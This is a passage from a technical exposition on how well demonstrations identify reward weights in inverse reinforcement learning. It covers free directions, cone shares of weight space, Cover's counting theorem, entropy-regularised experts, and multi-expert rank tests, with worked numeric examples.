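The rank r counts a feature difference of a millionth the same as a difference of 1. The strength of the constraints can be measured using a matrix D whose rows are differences between reachable feature expectations. For a unit vector v, the length of Dv measures how much the differences in return change when the weights move one unit along v. A singular value decomposition of D gives k perpendicular directions and the length of Dv for each, which is its singular value. If the rows span all the differences,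 the free directions are those with a singular value of zero, and a small positive singular value means a direction is only weakly constrained. Unlike r, the singular values depend on units, because measuring a feature in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its column of D by 100.

A simplified coin game has two features, getting the coin and touching the right-hand wall. In 99% of levels the coin is at the wall, and the agent can either do both or stay put. In the other 1% the coin is elsewhere, and the agent can get the coin, touch the wall or stay put. Compared with always staying put, doing both in the first group of levels adds (0.99, 0.99) to the feature expectations. In the second group, getting the coin adds (0.01, 0) and touching the wall adds (0, 0.01). With these three rows, D has a singular value of 1.40 for raising both weights together and 0.01 for raising one while lowering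 the other. Both values are nonzero, so D has rank 2 and neither direction is free.

Suppose the expert wants only the coin, so the true weights are (1, 0). If we know its policy exactly, the ordinary levels imply w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0, which half of all weight directions satisfy. The unusual levels add w₁ ≥ w₂ and w₁ ≥ 0, which leaves a quarter. The same quarter would remain if half the levels were unusual, because an exact inequality doesn't depend on how often it applies.

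How often unusual levels occur matters as soon as there is any error. An expert who always goes for the coin loses only 0.01 under the weights (0, 1), which reward only the wall. If we allow the expert to fall short of the optimum by up to 0.015 under weights of length one, all the weights with w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0 are consistent again, so the unusual levels no longer rule any of them out. The unusual levels may also be missing from the data. A sample of 100 levels has a 37% chance of containing none, and it takes about 300 levels to bring that chance down to 5%.

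Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show how badly a weak constraint can mislead a learner. Their example has two states, a true reward of 1 for being in state 1, and experts who randomise. In one environment, the agent's actions have no effect on where it goes. In another, one action in state 0 shifts the probability of the next state by a small amount β. For every β above zero, the two environments together pass the standard rank test for identifying the reward up to a constant. Yet the exact opposite of the true reward explains the first expert perfectly, and under it the second expert falls short of the optimum by an amount that shrinks with β. In a third environment, where the agent can choose to remain in state 1, acting on this reversed reward loses about 4.81, compared with a total of 10 for a reward of 1 at every step.

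When experts randomise, we can also measure how weakly their behaviour constrains a weight direction by the number of demonstrations needed to estimate it. The usual methods fit weights by minimising a loss, and the curvature of the loss in each direction corresponds to a squared singular value. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that a learner needs more demonstrations to estimate a direction with low curvature, and cannot estimate one with zero curvature from any number of demonstrations. Its method removes the zero-curvature directions before fitting, so that sampling noise cannot shift the estimate along them.

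If an expert in the coin game has weights (1, 0) and chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, the curvature is about 120 times lower for the difference between the two weights than for their sum. A learner would therefore need roughly a hundred times as many demonstrations to estimate the difference as precisely as the sum. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the zero-curvature directions are the same whatever the weights. The curvature in other directions depends on the weights, so one of those directions can be hard to estimate from one expert and easier from another.

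### When a free direction matters

Free directions do no harm in the environment where the expert acted. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) points out that an agent facing the same task repeatedly needs only one full demonstration, which it can copy from then on.

A direction that was free in training is harmless in a new environment if it is free there too. Otherwise, adding a large enough multiple of it to the weights changes which policies are optimal. Suppose an expert with weights (2, 1, −1) acts in environment B, which has three routes. It takes route 1, and would do the same if we subtracted 3 from every weight to get (−1, −2, −4), or added 2 to get (4, 3, 1). In environment C, the agent sets three switches. It turns on the first two with the true weights, none with the lowered weights, and all three with the raised weights. Using weights inferred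 in C to act in B would be safe, because C has no free directions.

Setting a free weight to zero is still a choice. In the experiments with 50 features, the designer had in mind rewards of 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. If a robot with terrain indicators used these two weights and gave lava a weight of zero, it would prefer lava to grass. The training environment contains no evidence against that ranking, so the designer has to rule it out through prior knowledge or demonstrations in other environments.

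Adding a constant to the reward is harmless in a much wider range of tasks. For rewards that depend on the state, Amin and colleagues prove that two rewards lead to the same optimal policies in all tasks exactly when they differ by a constant. The scale of the unknown reward also matters in their setting because tasks can add known rewards to it. The result also requires every run to last equally long. If the agent can end a run early, a positive constant gives it a reason to continue, and a negative one gives it a reason to stop.

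The harm from the other free directions depends on how much the new environment differs from the old one. For experts who randomise, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2024 paper bounds the loss from using a reward learned in one environment to act in another. Apart from estimation error, the bound grows with the squared sine of the largest angle between the two environments' shaping subspaces. Small changes in the transition probabilities keep this angle small, so a reward learned on a dry road could still work well on a slightly wet one. The bound assumes that both environments have the same states and actions and that the expert visits every state, so it does not cover lava that the expert never encountered.

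## How much of weight space one demonstration leaves

Free directions limit what any expert in an environment could reveal. Suppose again that we know one expert's policy exactly. We can then measure how much that expert reveals by the share of weight directions that remain consistent with that policy.

A linear function on a polytope reaches its highest value at a corner, so every weight vector makes at least one corner of the feature polytope optimal. Two corners tie only if the weight vector is perpendicular to the difference between them. For each pair of corners, such vectors form a hyperplane, which has a share of zero, and there are finitely many pairs. The corners' cones therefore cover weight space and overlap only on their boundaries. Their shares add up to one, so the average share is one divided by the number of corners.

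The coin game has six deterministic policies, since the agent has two options in ordinary levels and three in unusual ones. Five of them are corners. The sixth, which does both things in ordinary levels and stays put in unusual ones, is not a corner because it would require two weights with a positive sum when neither is positive, which is impossible. Three of the corners each have 1/4 of weight space and the other two each have 1/8, for an average of 1/5. *Successor Feature Sets* (2021) plots a similar case, a 3×3 grid with two features. The feature expectations reachable from one of its cells form a shape with five corners, each optimal under a different reward.

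Geometers call a corner's share of weight space its external angle, the term used in *Angle sums of random polytopes* (2020). With two features, a corner with an interior angle of θ degrees has a share of (180 − θ)/360, so sharper corners have larger shares.

The differences can be large. For the driver who can travel at 40, 50 or 60 mph, with speed and its square as features, the three points lie on a shallow curve, which makes 50 mph a very blunt corner. If we measure speed in hundreds of miles per hour, the shares are about 49% for 40 mph, 1.6% for 50 mph and 49% for 60 mph. If we measure it in miles per hour instead, the share for 50 mph drops to 0.03%, although the same rewards explain the choice. A share therefore means little until we fix the units of the features.

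Lazzati and Metelli prove that the sets of rewards consistent with different policies can also differ in size when every state-action pair has its own indicator. They measure volume inside the cube of rewards between −1 and 1, which a common Bayesian prior treats as equally likely, so their volumes are not exactly shares of directions. They regard the difference in size as a bias, because this prior makes some policies more likely than others before any demonstration is seen. Their alternative prior bounds the values and advantages that a reward produces (an advantage is the gain or loss from taking a given action before returning to the policy). This makes all deterministic policies equally likely, but the prior depends on the environment.

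*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) bounds a different quantity, the volume of possible penalties on unused actions that remains once additional, imperfect experts are known. This volume excludes the shaping terms.

The average of 1/5 in the coin game counts each corner equally. If we draw the expert's weights at random, they are more likely to fall in a large cone than a small one. The expected share of weight space left is then the sum of the squared shares, or about 0.22. This equals the plain average only when all the cones are the same size.

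When we see only part of a policy, we can also add up the tiles of all the policies that fit what we saw. Suppose that going left leads to one outcome and going right leads to a choice of two, with a separate feature for each outcome and no difference in timing. Each outcome is best for a third of all weight directions, so if we see the expert go right, two thirds of the directions remain. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines an action's optimality probability as the probability that the action is optimal under a chosen distribution over reward functions, and also finds that some actions are optimal for more reward functions than others.

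Adding a feature cannot raise the average share. The old polytope is a projection of the new one, and at least one new corner projects onto each old corner, so the number of corners cannot fall. But an individual expert's share can rise. In the two-state example where only the zero reward was consistent, adding the second feature raised the share from 0 to 1/4.

### Three cones of the same dimension

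If an expert takes the first of two routes in environment A, that choice implies one inequality, w · (p − q) ≥ 0. Half of all directions for w satisfy it, regardless of the number of features k.

If the expert takes route 1 in environment B, w₁ must be the largest weight. The weight vectors consistent with each route form a cone, giving k cones in total. Relabelling the routes turns any cone into any other without changing the distribution of directions, so each cone has a 1/k share of the directions.

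In environment C, each switch reveals the sign of one weight. There are 2^k sign patterns, and reversing the sign of a weight turns one pattern's cone into another's, so the cones are equal in size and each takes up 2^(−k) of weight space.

All three experts are at corners, so their cones all have dimension k. At k = 100, the shares in A, B and C are 1/2, 1/100 and about 8 × 10^(−31). If we count each halving of the share as one bit, the demonstrations provide 1, 6.6 and 100 bits. Adding a 101st feature leaves the share unchanged in A, lowers it by about 1% in B and halves it in C.

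The share of weight space can be much smaller even when the cone keeps its full dimension. In the environment with 100 states and 4 actions, suppose every policy reaches every state and each state-action pair has its own indicator feature. The polytope then has 4^100 corners, so the average share is about 10^(−60). The cone at each corner still has all 400 dimensions, of which 100 are free.

Deleting the free directions would not change the shares. If we draw each weight independently from a standard normal distribution, the weight vector has a uniformly random direction. Only the part of this vector perpendicular to the free directions determines which corner is optimal, and that part also has a uniformly random direction, within a space of r dimensions.

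Prior knowledge affects the share. If a designer already knows that every weight in C is positive, turning on all the switches is the only optimal policy, so seeing an expert do this rules out nothing.

### Small cones can be wide

If only a small share of weight space remains, we might expect the remaining weight vectors to be close together. We can check by drawing two of them at random and computing the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

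Let g and h be independent vectors of k standard normal weights, both restricted to the expert's cone. The length of such a vector is independent of its direction, and only the direction determines whether it lies in the cone. If L is the mean length, the mean of g · h is therefore L² times the mean cosine. Since g and h are independent, the mean of g · h is also m · m, where m is the mean vector in the cone. This gives

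mean cosine = |m|² / L²,

where L² is very close to k − ½.

If the expert in environment C turns on every switch, each weight is a normal variable restricted to positive values, with a mean of √(2/π), or about 0.80. With k weights, |m|² = 2k/π, and the mean cosine approaches 2/π, or about 0.64, as k grows. When k is large, the cosine combines many independent terms, so two random consistent weight vectors are almost always about 50 degrees apart. The result is the same for any other switch setting, because reversing the signs of the same weights in both vectors does not change the angle between them.

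For environment B, let M be the expected largest value among k independent standard normal variables. When route 1 is best, the mean of w₁ is M. Knowing which weight is largest does not change the expected sum of the weights, which is zero, so the other k − 1 weights must each average −M/(k − 1). Adding the squares gives

|m|² = M² + M²/(k − 1) = M² k/(k − 1).

M is never more than √(2 ln k), so the mean cosine is at most about 2 ln k / k. Individual cosines vary around the mean by about 1/√k. Both quantities tend to zero as k grows, so the two vectors become nearly perpendicular, as two unrelated vectors would be.

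In environment A, the mean vector points along p − q and has length √(2/π), so the mean cosine is roughly 0.64/k.

| Environment | Share, k = 10 | Share, k = 100 | Mean cosine, k = 10 | Mean cosine, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.07 | 0.006 |
| B | 1/10 | 1/100 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| C | 1/1,024 | 8 × 10^(−31) | 0.67 | 0.64 |

The demonstration in B with 100 features rules out 99% of weight directions, and two random survivors are still about 86 degrees apart.

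High-dimensional geometry mostly explains the result for C, which looks stranger because the share is so tiny. The most compact cone with a given share is circular, containing every direction within some angle of a central axis. With k features, its share shrinks roughly like the sine of that angle raised to the power k − 1. At k = 100, a circular cone with the same share as the one in C extends about 31 degrees from its axis. Nearly all of its directions lie close to the rim, and two random ones are about 42 degrees apart. For every direction to lie within 5 degrees of the axis, the share would have to fall to about 10^(−106).

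A wide cone does no harm while the agent stays in C, because every weight vector inside it leads to the same switch settings. Now suppose an expert turns on every switch in C, and the agent then moves to B with the same 100 features. The learner knows from the demonstration that all the weights are positive, but not which is largest, so it has a 1% chance of guessing the best route, the same as before. If the expert had turned on only 50 switches, the chance would be 2%. The learner fails because it needs the relative sizes of the weights and can learn only their signs from C. Free directions cannot be the cause, because C has none.

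### When arbitrary choices have a consistent reward

Suppose we see an expert make N separate choices, each between two options, instead of following one complete policy. Let xᵢ be the features of the first option in choice i minus those of the second. Choosing the first option implies w · xᵢ ≥ 0, and choosing the second reverses the inequality. There are 2^N possible patterns of choices, and we can count how many of them some weight vector would explain without ties.

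The number turns out not to depend on the details of the options. Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, state the result for difference vectors in general position, meaning that any k of them are linearly independent (or all of them, if there are fewer than k). They trace it to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ludwig Schläfli, with the cases of two and three dimensions going back to Jakob Steiner in 1826. Write R(N, k) for the number of patterns with a consistent reward. Then

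R(N, k) = 2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, k−1)],

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n.

The proof, which Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, sets out briefly, adds one choice at a time. Each choice contributes a flat boundary through the origin, and N boundaries divide weight space into R(N, k) regions, one for each consistent pattern. A new boundary splits every region it passes through into two. The new boundary is itself a space of k − 1 dimensions, which the old boundaries divide into R(N, k−1) pieces, and each piece splits one region. Therefore

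R(N+1, k) = R(N, k) + R(N, k−1).

One boundary creates two regions, and repeating the step for each additional boundary gives the formula. For example, when k = 2, N lines through the origin divide the plane into 2N wedges.

Now suppose the expert flips a fair coin for every choice. All 2^N patterns are equally likely, so the probability that a consistent reward exists is R(N, k)/2^N, or

2^(−(N−1)) × [C(N−1, 0) + … + C(N−1, k−1)].

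Cover and Efron credit this probabilistic version to Wendel (1962). The same formula gives the probability that N random half-spaces through the origin share interior points, if their directions are independent and drawn from a smooth distribution symmetric about the origin.

The expression equals the chance of getting fewer than k heads in N − 1 fair coin tosses. When N = 2k, there are 2k − 1 tosses, so getting fewer than k heads means getting more tails than heads, which has probability 1/2. When N is at most k, there are too few tosses to get k heads, so the probability is 1.

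The R(N, k) regions also tile weight space, so their average share is 1/R(N, k). A further comparison remains undecided if its boundary passes through the region that is left, and the proof above shows that this happens for a fraction R(N, k−1)/R(N, k) of the regions. For k = 10 the results are:

| Number of choices | Chance that coin-flip choices have a consistent reward | Average share if they do | Chance that a further comparison is undecided |
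|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1/1,024 | 99.8% |
| 20 | 1/2 | 1/524,288 | 65% |
| 40 | about 1 in 1,900 | about 1 in 586 million | 28% |

Environment C with ten switches matches the first row, because each switch is a separate choice about a separate weight. In the other rows, predictions can be poor even when little of weight space remains. After 20 choices, only about two millionths of it remain on average, yet most new comparisons could still go either way. Cover made the same point in 1965 about classifying new data points, which is likely to be ambiguous unless the number of examples exceeds a threshold he called the capacity, here 2k.

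With many features, a consistent reward may not be evidence that the expert wants anything. A learner with 100 features can explain any 100 choices in general position, including coin flips, and fit them as well as it would fit a careful expert's choices. The fit becomes informative only when the number of choices is well above twice the number of features. If ten features explain 40 choices, the expert is unlikely to have been flipping coins, because ten features could explain 40 random choices only about once in 1,900 attempts.

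As N/k increases, the probability that some linear reward is consistent with coin-flip choices falls from near 1 to near 0, and the fall is more abrupt when k is larger. With 10 features, the probability is 91% at N = 15 and 15% at N = 25. With 100 features, it is above 99.99% at N = 150 and below 0.1% at N = 250.

### Constraints in real decision problems

Real choices rarely produce difference vectors in general position, partly because features may be redundant in the environment. If the difference vectors span only r dimensions but are otherwise in general position, the count is R(N, r) and the threshold is 2r. Redundant features therefore do not help a learner explain arbitrary choices.

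Let s be the largest number such that every set of s difference vectors is linearly independent. In *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) prove that if s is at least 1 and smaller than r, the number of patterns with a consistent reward lies strictly between R(N, s) and R(N, r). For data drawn from a union of lower-dimensional pieces, they show that the threshold is twice the dimension spanned by the smallest piece.

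Suppose an expert in environment B compares all 45 pairs of ten routes. A consistent reward must rank the routes, so exactly 10!, or about 3.6 million, patterns of choices are possible. The difference vectors have r = 9, because raising all the weights equally changes nothing. They have s = 2, because the difference between routes 1 and 3 is the sum of the differences between 1 and 2 and between 2 and 3. The bounds on the number of patterns are therefore 90 and about 448 million. Assuming general position within the nine dimensions would overestimate the number by a factor of more than 100, because it ignores that preferring 1 to 2 and 2 to 3 settles the comparison between 1 and 3.

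Structure can also make arbitrary behaviour easier to explain than the random model predicts. An expert in C with ten switches implicitly rejects 1,023 other settings, and each rejection gives a linear inequality on the weights. If these inequalities defined random half-spaces, the chance that some weight vector satisfied them all would be about 10^(−286). In fact some weight vector always does, even if the expert sets every switch by flipping a coin, because each setting is a corner of the cube. The ten inequalities from changing one switch at a time imply all the others.

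The inequalities from a single decision are correlated too, since they all involve the option the expert chose. Suppose an expert picks one of 11 options at random, and the only feature (k = 1) takes a different value for each option. A nonzero weight explains the choice only if the chosen option has the highest or lowest value, which happens 2 times in 11, or 18% of the time. If the ten inequalities were independent random half-spaces, a nonzero weight would satisfy all of them only 0.2% of the time.

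An expert may also make the same choice in similar situations. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) extends Cover's method to the corresponding problem in classification by counting only the labelings that give all variants of an input the same label. For an expert driver, the variants could be road scenes that differ only in lighting. A hundred such scenes would constrain the reward less than a hundred unrelated decisions.

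The structure of the environment determines which of these effects dominates, so the threshold of 2k is only a rough guide to whether a fit is meaningful. A direct check is to take randomly chosen policies in the same environment and use linear programming to count how many have a consistent reward that makes at least one other policy worse. If most do, finding such a reward for the expert is weak evidence that the features capture what the expert cares about.

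## When behaviour gives equations instead of inequalities

An expert who always takes the best action shows only that the other actions are no better. We can learn more from an expert who usually takes better actions but sometimes takes worse ones, provided we know how the frequency of an action depends on its value.

A common model gives the expert a bonus for randomness. The entropy of its choice in state s, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), is zero if it always takes the same action and largest if it takes all actions equally often. An entropy-regularised expert maximises the expected discounted total of the reward plus λ times the entropy, where λ > 0 sets how much randomness is worth. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain, the best policy then takes every action with positive probability:

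π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ).

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total, including later bonuses, from taking action a in state s and then continuing optimally. The value V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ) makes the probabilities sum to one. If we take logarithms and compare two actions in the same state, V(s) cancels:

λ log π(a|s) − λ log π(b|s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b).

Suppose an expert in environment B takes route 1 with probability 0.7 and route 2 with probability 0.3. If the expert were exactly optimal, we could learn nothing from the exact probabilities. For an entropy-regularised expert with λ = 1, they imply that w₁ exceeds w₂ by 0.85, and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 would imply a gap of 4.6.

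### What one expert leaves open

Since Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, we can solve for the reward:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′).

The policy gives us the first term, and the other two form a shaping term. Cao and colleagues prove that replacing V with any function v of the state gives a reward that explains the policy, and that all rewards explaining the policy have this form. Every v works because inserting the resulting reward into the formula for V(s) turns the exponentials into π(a|s) exp(v(s)/λ). These sum to exp(v(s)/λ) over the actions, so v is the expert's value function under this reward and the policy is unchanged.

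With S states and A actions, one expert therefore leaves S degrees of freedom in the reward. Counting gives the same answer. The reward has SA entries, but the action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy supplies only S(A − 1) independent numbers.

Suppose the reward is linear in k features and every state is reachable. If two weight vectors explain the same policy, their rewards differ by a shaping term, so the weight vectors differ by a free direction. Conversely, adding any free direction to a solution gives another solution. The consistent weights are therefore one solution plus the free subspace, a set of dimension k − r, where r is the dimension of the feature polytope. If the expert is instead deterministic and at a corner of the polytope, the consistent weights form a cone with all k dimensions.

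How much the equations help depends on the environment. In A, the single equation fixes w · (p − q) and leaves k − 1 dimensions. In B, the weights lie on a line, because adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the behaviour. In C, the expert turns on switch j with probability p_j, and w_j = λ log(p_j/(1 − p_j)), so only one weight vector remains. Unlike a deterministic expert in C, this expert reveals the sizes of the weights as well as their signs, so a learner could use them to choose correctly in B.

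*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) applies the same counting argument to a player who responds to an opponent's fixed policy. If the player has fewer than k + 1 actions, its choices cannot determine k weights.

These results assume that we know λ. Doubling both λ and the weights gives the same policy, so if we don't know λ, the scale of the weights is unknown again and the set usually gains a dimension.

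Equations are also harder to satisfy by accident than inequalities. In the environment with 100 states and 4 actions, the policy supplies 300 independent numbers. Ten features can fit at most ten of them, which leaves 290 for testing whether the model is right.

### Two experts with the same reward

Observing a second expert in a different environment can remove most of the remaining freedom. Cao and colleagues showed that two experts with the same reward determine it up to a constant if their environments differ enough, and Rolland and colleagues turned this condition into a rank test. Each expert gives its own formula for the reward, so the two formulas must agree:

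λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′|s, a) v₁(s′) = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′|s, a) v₂(s′).

This is a system of SA linear equations in 2S unknowns, the values of v₁ and v₂. Adding a constant to the reward changes neither policy, so the coefficient matrix has rank at most 2S − 1. Rolland and colleagues prove that the two policies determine the reward up to a constant exactly when its rank is 2S − 1. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that identification fails when one shaping term in the first environment and another in the second turn the true reward into the same wrong reward.

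A robot with two rooms makes a small example. It can stay where it is or try to move to the other room, and γ = 0.5. In the first environment moving always works, and in the second the door jams half the time. The coefficients (up to sign) are:

| Room and action | v₁(1) | v₁(2) | v₂(1) | v₂(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1, stay | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Room 1, move | 1 | −0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
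| Room 2, stay | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Room 2, move | −0.5 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.75 |

Suppose a change to the reward is a shaping term in both environments. The two "stay" rows give v₁ = v₂ in each room. Either "move" row then gives 0.25 v₁(1) = 0.25 v₁(2), so the values are also the same in both rooms, and the change is a constant. One of the four degrees of freedom remains, so the rank is 3, which equals 2S − 1, and the two experts determine the reward up to a constant.

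If the door jammed only rarely, the rank would still be 3, but the equation separating the rooms would have tiny coefficients. Cao and colleagues note that the stability of the answer depends on the matrix's second-smallest singular value, since the smallest is always zero. According to Rolland and colleagues, if each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the truth in spectral norm, the test is reliable when this singular value exceeds ε√(2A) times the larger discount factor. Here the singular value is about 0.13, so the test is reliable for ε up to about 0.13.

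With k linearly independent features, Rolland and colleagues add the weights as k more unknowns, along with equations that set the reward equal to w · φ. If some weights produce a constant reward, the experts determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the enlarged matrix has rank 2S + k − 1. If no weights produce a constant reward, a rank of 2S + k means the experts determine the weights exactly. The number of free directions that the two environments share is 2S + k minus the rank.

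One expert may be enough to identify the reward if there are few enough features. If the robot's reward is w for being in room 1, then k = 1 and w is not free in the first environment, so the first expert's policy determines it. Rolland and colleagues' statement that a single expert cannot identify the reward applies to rewards with a separate value for every state and action.

They also prove that no number of experts can identify such an unrestricted reward if part of the state is exogenous, like the weather, and evolves independently of the rest of the state. This holds even if the climate differs between the experts' environments, because we can always add one constant to the rewards on rainy days and another on dry days without changing any expert's behaviour.

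### Experiments on grids and a model of a firm

Rolland and colleagues tested 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and the matrix had the required rank of 35 for every pair. They also used a 10×10 grid in which moves sometimes go to a random neighbouring cell. The behaviour of two experts determined the reward up to a constant when they faced different amounts of this noise, and also when they faced the same noise but had different discount factors.

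Adding wind to the grid gave 400 states, one for each combination of cell and wind direction. The agent does not affect the wind, so the reward could not be identified. Adding experts who had faced different winds narrowed the set of possible rewards until there were four experts, after which more experts made no difference. With four, any reward that fitted the experts also led to the right policy under a new wind distribution. This is possible because the rewards that still fit differ only by terms that are shaping terms in the new environment too.

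The last experiment shows the effect of features most clearly. A firm chooses how much to invest, given its capital and a productivity level it cannot influence. With 20 levels of each, there are 400 states. With two experts facing different productivity shocks, the matrix had rank 552, well short of the 799 needed, so a 248-dimensional set of rewards remained. Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three features: output, capital after depreciation, and investment. The enlarged matrix had rank 803, or 2 × 400 + 3, and they recovered the true weights of 1, 1 and −1 exactly. The restriction helped because these three features could not express any reward in the 248 free dimensions.

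### How precisely we can estimate the weights

The rank tests assume exact policies, but demonstrations give only estimates. The standard way to fit weights to demonstrations is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) summarises. Let φ(ξ) be the k feature totals of a trajectory ξ. The model assumes that

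P(ξ | w) = exp(w · φ(ξ)) / Z(w),

where Z(w) is the sum of the exponentials over all trajectories. If the demonstrations have average feature totals m, their average log-likelihood is w · m − log Z(w). The derivative of log Z(w) is the expected vector of feature totals under the model, so the gradient is m minus that expectation, and the best-fitting weights make the two equal.

Differentiating the expectation once more gives

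∂E[φᵢ]/∂w_j = E[φᵢφ_j] − E[φᵢ] E[φ_j],

which is the covariance of features i and j across trajectories. The curvature of the negative log-likelihood is therefore the covariance matrix of the feature totals, H. Along a unit vector u, the curvature is the variance of u · φ(ξ). If this is zero, every trajectory has the same total along u, so u is a free direction.

In the other directions, the covariance also tells us how large the errors are. With n independent demonstrations, m differs from its expectation by a random error with covariance H/n. Dividing by the curvature turns this into an error in the weights with covariance H⁻¹/n, when n is large. The expected squared error, summed over all the weights, is then about

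trace(H⁻¹) / n.

If the k features vary independently with the same variance σ², this equals k/(nσ²), which is proportional to k. The three toy environments show how much this result depends on that condition. The table assumes that all the true weights are zero, so the expert takes every option equally often. It also assumes that the two routes in A have feature vectors one unit apart.

| Environment | Free directions | Squared error in the remaining directions |
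|---|---|---|
| A | k − 1 | 4/n |
| B | 1 | k(k − 1)/n |
| C | 0 | 4k/n |

Suppose we go from 10 features to 100 and want to keep the same squared error. In C we need 10 times as many demonstrations, and in B we need 110 times as many, because the expert takes each route only once in k attempts. In A we need no more than before, but we learn nothing about 90 additional directions.

More decisive experts make the weights harder to estimate. If every weight in C is 3, the expert turns on each switch about 95% of the time, and we need 5.5 times as many demonstrations as when the weights are zero. Correlated features also make the weights harder to estimate. Two features with equal variances and a correlation of 0.99 give about 50 times the squared error of two uncorrelated ones.

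The covariance argument requires deterministic transitions. In a random environment, the number of rainy days varies between trajectories, so going by the covariance matrix, we would think we can estimate the weight on rain. Versions of the model that multiply the exponential by the transition probabilities treat the weather as if the expert partly chose it. Using them, we would infer from ordinary weather that the expert doesn't mind rain.

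Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) avoid this by minimising a different loss, the gap between the highest achievable return and the expert's return, including entropy bonuses. This loss stays convex when transitions are random, whereas the likelihood of the expert's actions may not. For linear rewards, they prove that the squared error, weighted by the curvature in each direction, shrinks as 1/n. Their lower bound nearly matches this rate when transitions are deterministic and the model is correct.

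### Smooth control problems

A deterministic expert can also give us equations if its actions are continuous. In the earlier example, choosing 50 miles per hour over 40 and 60 meant that the driver's weight on speed could be anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. If the driver could have chosen any speed, the derivative of the reward must be zero at 50, so the weight must be exactly 1.

Engineers call this version of the problem inverse optimal control, and usually write it in terms of costs. Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations*, worked out how much of a trajectory we must observe to recover k cost weights. Suppose the system has q state variables and m control inputs. At every time step, a small change to any input must leave the total cost unchanged to first order, which gives m equations. The total also includes costs after the observed segment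 ends, and q unknown numbers summarise how the final observed state affects them. There are k + q unknowns in all, and we can find them only up to a common multiple, so we need k + q − 1 independent equations. The segment must therefore contain at least

(k + q − 1)/m

time steps, rounded up.

Jin and colleagues tested their method on a simulated arm with two joints, for which q = 4 and m = 2. The true cost used two features, the squared torques at the joints, and the researchers added as many as four irrelevant ones. The formula gives a minimum of 3 steps with two features and 5 with six. With measurement noise, the average length needed was far greater: 101 steps with two features and 414 with six, out of a total of 2,000. The error in the weights stayed below 0.4% of their overall size. Here too, noise matters more than the number of equations. With two features, increasing the noise tenfold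 raised the average length to 289 steps.

If the candidate features allow two different explanations of the whole trajectory, the rank stays below k + q − 1 however long we watch. The rank can reach k + q if the features are too few to explain the trajectory, which leaves only the zero solution. Designers can use this to detect a missing feature.

### Choosing the reward that needs the fewest features

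When several rewards satisfy the equations, we may want a rule for choosing one. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) use least squares, weighting states and actions by how often the expert visits them. They present this rule as a convention for picking one representative, since the ambiguity remains.

In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) look for the consistent reward that needs the fewest features. Their rewards can change over time, and they don't assume the features are known. The number of features needed is the rank of the matrix whose columns are the rewards at each time step. Finding the consistent reward with the lowest rank is hard in general, so they minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values instead. This minimisation is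 convex because the consistent rewards satisfy linear equations.

In their test, an agent on a 5×5 grid was rewarded for reaching home or water, and the weights on these two goals drifted over 50 steps. Given the exact policy, the method recovered both features once the researchers aligned its answer with the true features. The learned reward also transferred to grids with barriers or sticky cells, where the optimal policy for that reward predicted the true expert's behaviour better than the alternatives they tested.

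The rule excludes no reward when the reward is constant over time and we may invent features, because any reward can serve as its own single feature. With fixed features, the rule can produce ties. If the true weights in B are (2, 1, −1), as before, the vectors (0, −1, −3), (1, 0, −2) and (3, 2, 0) are all consistent with the behaviour and have two nonzero weights each, but they can lead to different switch settings in C. If the true weights are (2, 0, 0), the rule selects only those weights.

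Estimated policies cause another problem because the equations contain logarithms of probabilities, so mistaking a probability of 0.01 for 0.001 changes the inferred value by 2.3λ. Shehab and colleagues also tried choosing the reward that changes least often, in tasks where the true reward changed five times. They needed 8 million trajectories to find all five changes consistently, and with 200,000 they found about one.

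### Dependence on the model of randomness

The equations are correct only if the assumption about why the expert varies its actions is correct. Suppose an expert in B takes three routes with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With an entropy bonus and λ = 1, route 1 is worth 1.25 more than route 2, which is worth 0.69 more than route 3. If a penalty of half the sum of the squared probabilities replaces the entropy bonus, differences in value equal differences in probability, so the gaps are 0.5 and 0.1.

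These answers differ in more than scale. Suppose a new environment offers a choice between route 2 and a gamble that leads to route 1 a quarter of the time and to route 3 otherwise. Route 2 is better under the first model, and the gamble is better under the second. Both models fit the observed probabilities perfectly, so we cannot tell which is right from more demonstrations in the same environment.

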